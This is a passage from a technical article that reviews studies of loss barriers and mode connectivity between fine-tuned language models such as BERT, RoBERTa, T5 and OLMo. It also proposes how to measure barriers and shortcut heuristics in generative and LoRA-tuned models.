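The comparison also doesn't show why RoBERTa differs from BERT. Juneja and colleagues suggest that clusters like BERT's may be a sign that a model could benefit from longer pretraining. But RoBERTa was also pretrained with a different objective and settings, so any of these changes could be responsible. The length of fine-tuning also matters, since RoBERTa-base relied on word overlap far less after six passes through MNLI than after one.

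### A RoBERTa study that found no barriers

Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, also fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on MNLI. They trained five models that differed only in their seed and interpolated between the weights of all ten pairs. On average, the interpolated models did at least as well as the original models. Random mixtures of all five models also did well, which suggests that the low-loss region includes the space between the lines connecting the pairs.

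This seems to contradict the barriers in the other RoBERTa experiment, but the two studies measured different things. Gueta and colleagues removed each mixture's classifier head and trained a new one, keeping the rest of the network fixed. They did this so that they could compare models fine-tuned on different tasks. A new head can also repair a bad mixture, as the toy network with the loss (1 − w₁w₂)² shows. Suppose that w₁ stands for the main network and w₂ for the head:

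| Network | w₁ | w₂ | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Half-and-half mixture | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 0.32 |
| The same mixture with a new head | 1.25 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

The barrier disappears because the new head adjusts to the mixed network. A new head could also reduce the barrier in RoBERTa if part of that barrier comes from a mismatch between the mixed head and the layers below it.

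Averaging over pairs can also hide a barrier. If one of the five runs were in a different basin from the others, four of the ten pairs would have a barrier. A rise of 0.03 on those four lines would cancel a fall of 0.02 on the other six, and the average curve would look flat. Even if RoBERTa had a minority cluster as common as BERT's smaller one, a sample of five runs would miss it about half the time.

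A new study should measure barriers with the original heads and report every pair. A second measurement, after refitting the mixed network's head, is also useful. If the barrier disappears, the rest of the network still contains the information needed for the task.

Gueta and colleagues also grouped models without interpolating. They subtracted the pretrained weights from each fine-tuned model and compared the directions of the resulting changes, using cosine similarity. This sorted the models by fine-tuning dataset with 98% accuracy. Euclidean distance did not give clear clusters, probably because weights grow during training by amounts that have little to do with the data.

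The two measures can disagree. For example, if three runs change two weights by (1, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1), the first two move in the same direction, but they are 2 apart, while the first and third are only about 1.41 apart.

Separating datasets is much easier than separating heuristics learned from the same dataset. Still, cosine similarity takes about as little compute as distance, so it is worth trying on a new model before computing a matrix of loss barriers.

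### T5 and the effect of adapters

Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, studied T5-base, a model that produces text. They fine-tuned pairs of copies on MNLI and on ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task. The copies in each pair differed in one respect, such as the order of the examples, the starting weights, the learning rate or the batch size. The researchers then tested 24 mixtures along the line between the two copies.

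When all the weights were trained, performance did not drop significantly along the line between the two copies. This held after 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 steps, even when the copies were trained on separate halves of MNLI. The best mixture of the two was slightly more accurate than the better copy, for example 87.88% against 87.52% after 50,000 steps.

Qin and colleagues also trained adapters, which are small modules added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. The adapters had 2.38% as many trainable weights as the full model. Two adapters that started from the same weights but saw the data in different orders were connected by a straight line, with a slight drop in performance near the midpoint. Two adapters with different random starting weights had a large drop along the straight line between them, but a curved path connected them without a significant drop.

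The researchers suggest that more trainable weights may make models easier to connect. Weight symmetries are another possible explanation. Two copies of T5 start with their neurons in the same order because they share a pretrained model, but the neurons in two randomly initialized adapters have no common order. The adapters could therefore learn the same function and still have a barrier between them. Adapters with the same starting weights connect well, which fits this explanation, but aligning the adapters before interpolating would test it directly.

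T5 may also have fewer barriers because it normally outputs its label as text, using its pretrained output layer. Ordinary BERT fine-tuning starts with a random classifier head, and training that head first made most of BERT's clustering disappear. Qin and colleagues had to add small random noise to the pretrained weights to give two fully fine-tuned T5 models different starting points.

The T5 results are stronger evidence that barriers are infrequent than that clusters are absent. Qin and colleagues repeated each experiment three times and reported the average. If 12% of T5 runs belonged to a separate group, as in BERT, there would be about a 50% chance that none of the three pairs combined runs from different groups (0.79³ = 0.49). Qin and colleagues also didn't set a threshold for a significant drop or test the models on a diagnostic set.

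### The hypothesis that longer pretraining merges the basins

T5 and RoBERTa both had more pretraining than BERT, which suggests that BERT's clusters come from too little pretraining. A briefly pretrained model may contain several features that are about equally useful for the new task, so chance determines which ones a fine-tuning run relies on. With longer pretraining, one set of features might become clearly the most useful. Every run would then use that set and end up in the same basin.

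Qin and colleagues tested part of this idea by pretraining a RoBERTa-base model from scratch and saving it at several stages. From each checkpoint, they fine-tuned two copies on MNLI with different starting weights. The copies became better connected as pretraining went on, and after 6,250 steps performance no longer dropped between them.

Step 6,250 is very early in pretraining. At 2,048 text sequences per step, the model had seen about 12.8 million sequences. BERT's pretraining used 256 sequences per step for a million steps, or 20 times as many in total. If 12.8 million sequences were enough to prevent barriers in every model, there would be none between BERT runs on MNLI, but some pairs have them. The experiment tested three pairs per checkpoint, which may have been too few to reveal a minority group. It also measured performance rather than the convexity gap, so it could have missed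 smaller humps in the loss.

The hypothesis also combines three claims that need separate tests, namely that longer pretraining lowers the barriers, removes the clusters and reduces reliance on shallow rules. In the RoBERTa experiment of Juneja and colleagues, the clusters disappeared and HANS-LO accuracy improved, but the barriers stayed about the same size. Even if all the runs shared a basin, they could all have learned the same bad heuristic.

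### Disturbing one of two identical runs

Kwok and colleagues provide a more precise test of how pretraining affects barriers. Their method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model for a chosen number of steps.
2. Copy the model and slightly disturb the copy's weights.
3. Finish training both models on the same examples in the same order, with all other random choices identical.
4. Measure the barrier between them in the training loss.

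The disturbance is usually the gradient from one extra batch of examples, which imitates one more training step. Kwok and colleagues rescale it to a chosen size, where 0.01 is about 1% of the size of the network's weights at random initialization.

Disturbing a single training step shows how large a disturbance is needed to separate two runs and how late in training it still has an effect, whereas comparing ordinary seeds shows only whether the runs separate. Runs with different seeds use different batches at every step, so the loss barriers between them should on average be at least as high as those from one disturbed step. A check on an image classifier confirmed this.

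The researchers applied the method to MultiBERT, a set of BERT models with public checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. They fine-tuned the checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps on five tasks. Earlier disturbances during fine-tuning consistently led to higher barriers. Longer pretraining did not consistently lower them, and the last checkpoint had the highest barriers on two tasks: QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and RTE, a small inference dataset.

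Kwok and colleagues suggest that the last checkpoint may have overfitted the pretraining data, which made it brittle. They point to its low accuracy before fine-tuning:

| Pretraining steps | QNLI, before fine-tuning | QNLI, after | RTE, before fine-tuning | RTE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 54% | 84% | 53% | 64% |
| 200,000 | 52% | 89% | 53% | 64% |
| 2,000,000 | 44% | 91% | 47% | 66% |

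The accuracy before fine-tuning is weak evidence for this. The classifier head is still random then, so the model is mostly guessing between two labels, and a score of 44% or 47% may be due to chance. After fine-tuning, the last checkpoint had the best accuracy on both tasks, so its higher barriers did not come with worse ordinary performance.

The pattern also appeared in OLMo-1B, a generative model with about a billion weights and public checkpoints from many stages of pretraining. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from checkpoints that had seen 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. Later checkpoints led to higher loss barriers between the fine-tuned models.

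The evidence on pretraining length now looks like this:

| Study | Models compared | Result with more pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Juneja and colleagues | BERT and RoBERTa, MNLI | similar barriers, no clear clusters |
| Qin and colleagues | checkpoints of one RoBERTa-base model, MNLI | drop in performance disappears early |
| Kwok and colleagues | three stages of MultiBERT, five tasks | no consistent trend, highest barriers from the last stage on QNLI and RTE |
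| Kwok and colleagues | three stages of OLMo-1B, GSM8K | higher barriers |

The hypothesis that more pretraining always brings runs closer together is therefore wrong. A weaker version could still hold if barriers first fall and later rise again. Qin and colleagues pretrained for at most 60,000 steps, or about 123 million sequences. If MultiBERT used BERT's batch size of 256, its three checkpoints were trained on about 5 million, 51 million and 512 million sequences. The last would be far beyond the range in which Qin and colleagues saw the connection improve.

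Kwok and colleagues did not measure heuristics, so none of this shows how pretraining affects them. To save compute, they also left out MNLI and QQP, the two tasks on which BERT's clusters are clearest. The effect of pretraining could be tested by fine-tuning many models on MNLI from each MultiBERT checkpoint and comparing their convexity gaps with their HANS-LO accuracy. With 38 runs per checkpoint, the number calculated earlier for a 12% minority, this would take about 620 GPU-hours at the rates Juneja and colleagues report.

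### Whether distance can replace barriers in other models

Plain distance worked about as well as barriers for BERT on MNLI and QQP. In the MultiBERT experiments, however, distance was barely related to barrier height, especially on QNLI and CoLA. The correlation between distance and barrier height was clearer in OLMo and looked more like the one in small image classifiers.

The two sets of BERT results don't necessarily conflict. Juneja and colleagues compared runs with different seeds, while Kwok and colleagues compared runs that received disturbances of different sizes at different times.

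The MultiBERT experiments also support the view that barriers reflect real differences between networks. On QNLI and on MRPC, a paraphrase task, pairs of models with higher barriers between them had less similar representations in their last layer. Kwok and colleagues also tried to align the BERT models by reordering neurons, but their algorithm left every neuron in its original place. This result agrees with what Juneja and colleagues found within attention heads, and has the same weakness.

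### When the pretraining seed decides the outcome

All these experiments compare runs that start from the same pretrained model. This is a serious limitation if the outcome is settled before fine-tuning begins. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* describes a setting where the outcome is mostly settled by then.

The researchers built an artificial world of 5,175 cities with known map coordinates. They pretrained small transformers on text statements about the cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the coordinates. They repeated this with 278 seeds. Then they fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. Each fine-tuning example used four cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The out-of-distribution test mixed cities from both regions.

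The best accuracy that a model reached on this test during fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%, depending on the pretraining seed. The researchers divided the models into four tiers:

| Tier | Accuracy on mixed regions | Number of pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Super | 40% or more | 3 |
| Good | 30–40% | 12 |
| Boundary | 20.5–30% | 47 |
| Bad | below 20.5% | 216 |

In-distribution accuracy did not show which models would fail on mixed regions. The median model reached 89%, and the models that failed often scored as well as those that succeeded.

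To compare the effects of the two kinds of seed, the researchers fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each, changing only the order of the examples. Models in the super, good and bad tiers stayed in the same tier across runs, and only the boundary models varied much.

For a pretrained model in the bad tier, comparing fine-tuning runs would be misleading. All the runs would fail on mixed regions, so barriers could not reveal a difference in behavior, even if they matched behavior perfectly. Someone who found no barriers might conclude that the runs had reliably learned the right rule. The method is most useful for boundary models, which make up 17% of the total.

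Measuring loss barriers between different pretrained models doesn't easily solve this problem, because weight symmetries alone can produce barriers. Comparing the models' behavior directly is simpler.

It is uncertain how far this applies to real language models. The transformers had only six layers, and the task depended on whether a model had learned a single map covering both regions. The researchers also copied the internal representation of a good model into a poor one, which improved the poor model's generalization. They reproduced this result in two larger language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but not the experiment with 278 seeds.

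The choice of pretrained copy seems to have a milder effect in BERT. In the MultiBERTs study, runs that shared a pretrained copy agreed only somewhat more often on HANS than runs that didn't, which leaves plenty of room for fine-tuning to make a difference. A sensible first check on a new model is therefore to fine-tune it with several seeds and see whether the diagnostic scores vary. If they don't, there is no difference in scores for the barriers to explain.

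### Basins that mean resistance to noise

Research on large language models also uses the word "basin" in another sense. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models' scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety stayed almost the same up to a certain amount of noise, then collapsed. The researchers call the region of stable scores a basin, and found that it was larger in larger models.

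This kind of basin surrounds one model, whereas a linearly connected basin is a region shared by several. A model could tolerate large random changes to its weights and still be separated from another fine-tuned model by a loss barrier, because very little of a random change lies along the line between the two. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random direction typically has only about 1/84,000 of its length along a given line (one divided by the square root of the number of weights).

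Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction and found that even a small step along it destroyed all the abilities they tested.

They also measured scores along the lines from Qwen2.5-7B to fine-tuned versions of it. One version had been trained for just ten steps on harmful requests. Along the line to that version, safety collapsed quickly, while scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. This is a useful example of two models that look alike on most tests but behave very differently on one, but the original model and its fine-tuned version had different training data. The BERT method compares sibling models trained on the same data, so this experiment doesn't show whether barriers can distinguish siblings.

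### Choosing a loss for generative models

The experiment by Chen and colleagues is also relevant to measuring barriers in generative models. They found basins when they scored each generated answer as right or wrong, but the curves were smooth when they used measures based on the probability of the text. Within a basin, the wording of an answer often changed while the final result stayed correct.

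A right-or-wrong score can therefore stay flat while the model changes considerably. For measuring barriers, the better choice is the usual training loss, computed on the answer only:

```
L  =  −(1/N) · sum over t of  log p(token t of the answer | question, earlier answer tokens)
```

N is the number of tokens in the answer. At each position, the model predicts the next token from the correct earlier tokens, so it doesn't need to generate any text.

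Averaging the loss over all tokens can hide a barrier, because the choice of rule may affect only a few of them. Suppose a written solution has 100 tokens and only two depend on which rule the model follows. If a mixture raises the loss on those two by 1.0 each, the average rises by 0.02, which could easily be smaller than the sampling error. It therefore helps to compute a second barrier from only the tokens that give the final answer. This still uses ordinary examples and doesn't require knowing the heuristic in advance.

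One should also decide whether longer answers count for more in the loss. Averaging over all tokens in the sample gives a 200-token solution ten times the weight of a 20-token one, while averaging within each example first gives them equal weight. Either is reasonable, but the choice has to be the same for every pair of models.

### Choosing a behavior score

A generative model also needs a diagnostic set on which two rules give different answers. Juneja and colleagues mention existing sets for tasks that turn one sequence into another, and tests of whether language models make verbs agree with their subjects. They recommend trying a wider range of tasks, because MNLI and QQP are both about the relationship between two sentences.

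A mathematics model might learn to add up every number in a problem. An invented example is "Tom has 3 apples and 2 pears. He buys 4 more apples. How many apples does he have?" The correct answer is 7, but the shortcut gives 9. If nearly all the training problems require every number they contain, both the shortcut and the correct method fit the training data, and different runs could learn different ones.

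The simplest score is the share of questions on which the model gives the right final answer. The share on which it gives the shortcut's answer is just as important, since a model that answers 5 is wrong for some other reason. When a model answers directly, a finer measure is its preference between the two:

```
preference  =  log p(correct answer) − log p(shortcut answer)
```

If the model gives 7 a probability of 20% and 9 a probability of 60%, its preference for 7 over 9 is ln(0.2/0.6), or about −1.1. This score can reveal a gradual change before the model's answer changes. It works best when the two answers have the same number of tokens, because longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. If the model writes out its reasoning first, it is better to score the final answer after that reasoning, since forcing an immediate answer could test a different ability.

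The method could also be applied to safety. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Llama2-7B gave harmful responses 5.5% of the time before fine-tuning on an ordinary instruction dataset and 31.8% afterward. One could fine-tune many copies on such a dataset with different seeds and test whether their rates of harmful responses differ. If they do, and the models also form clusters, one could check whether a model's cluster predicts its rate. This would be closer to the BERT experiment than comparing a safe model with one trained on harmful examples.

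### Full weights or adapters

Full fine-tuning is closest to the BERT experiments and avoids the problem of adapters with unrelated starting weights, but it takes a lot of storage. A model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 100 copies would take about 1.4 terabytes.

A popular alternative is LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A:

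```
W  =  W₀ + BA
```

Interpolating between two LoRA models can mean mixing the small matrices or mixing the full weights W. The results differ:

```
mixing B and A:          ½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂)
mixing the full weights: ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)
```

In the simplest case, each small matrix is a single number. If B₁ and A₁ are both 1, and B₂ and A₂ are both −1, both products are 1, so the models are identical. Averaging the small matrices gives 0 · 0 = 0, which removes everything the models learned, while averaging the full weights keeps the learned change at 1. Any barrier found by mixing the small matrices would come only from how LoRA represents the change.

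For LoRA, one should therefore multiply the small matrices together before interpolating. The adapters that Qin and colleagues used have hidden neurons of their own, so their matrices can't be combined this way. Starting every run from the same adapter weights reduces the problem, but then only the order of the examples differs between runs. A second group may then be rare, as with the CoLA models, so finding one may take many runs.

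The studies of T5, RoBERTa and OLMo described here do not test the main part of the BERT result in generative models, because none of them compares barriers with diagnostic scores across many seeds. A model the size of OLMo-1B would be a practical place to start, since Kwok and colleagues have already found barriers in OLMo-1B. Fine-tuning it 38 times would give 703 pairs and 6,327 mixtures to evaluate. Scoring all 38 models on the diagnostic set first would show whether the seeds produce a difference worth explaining.
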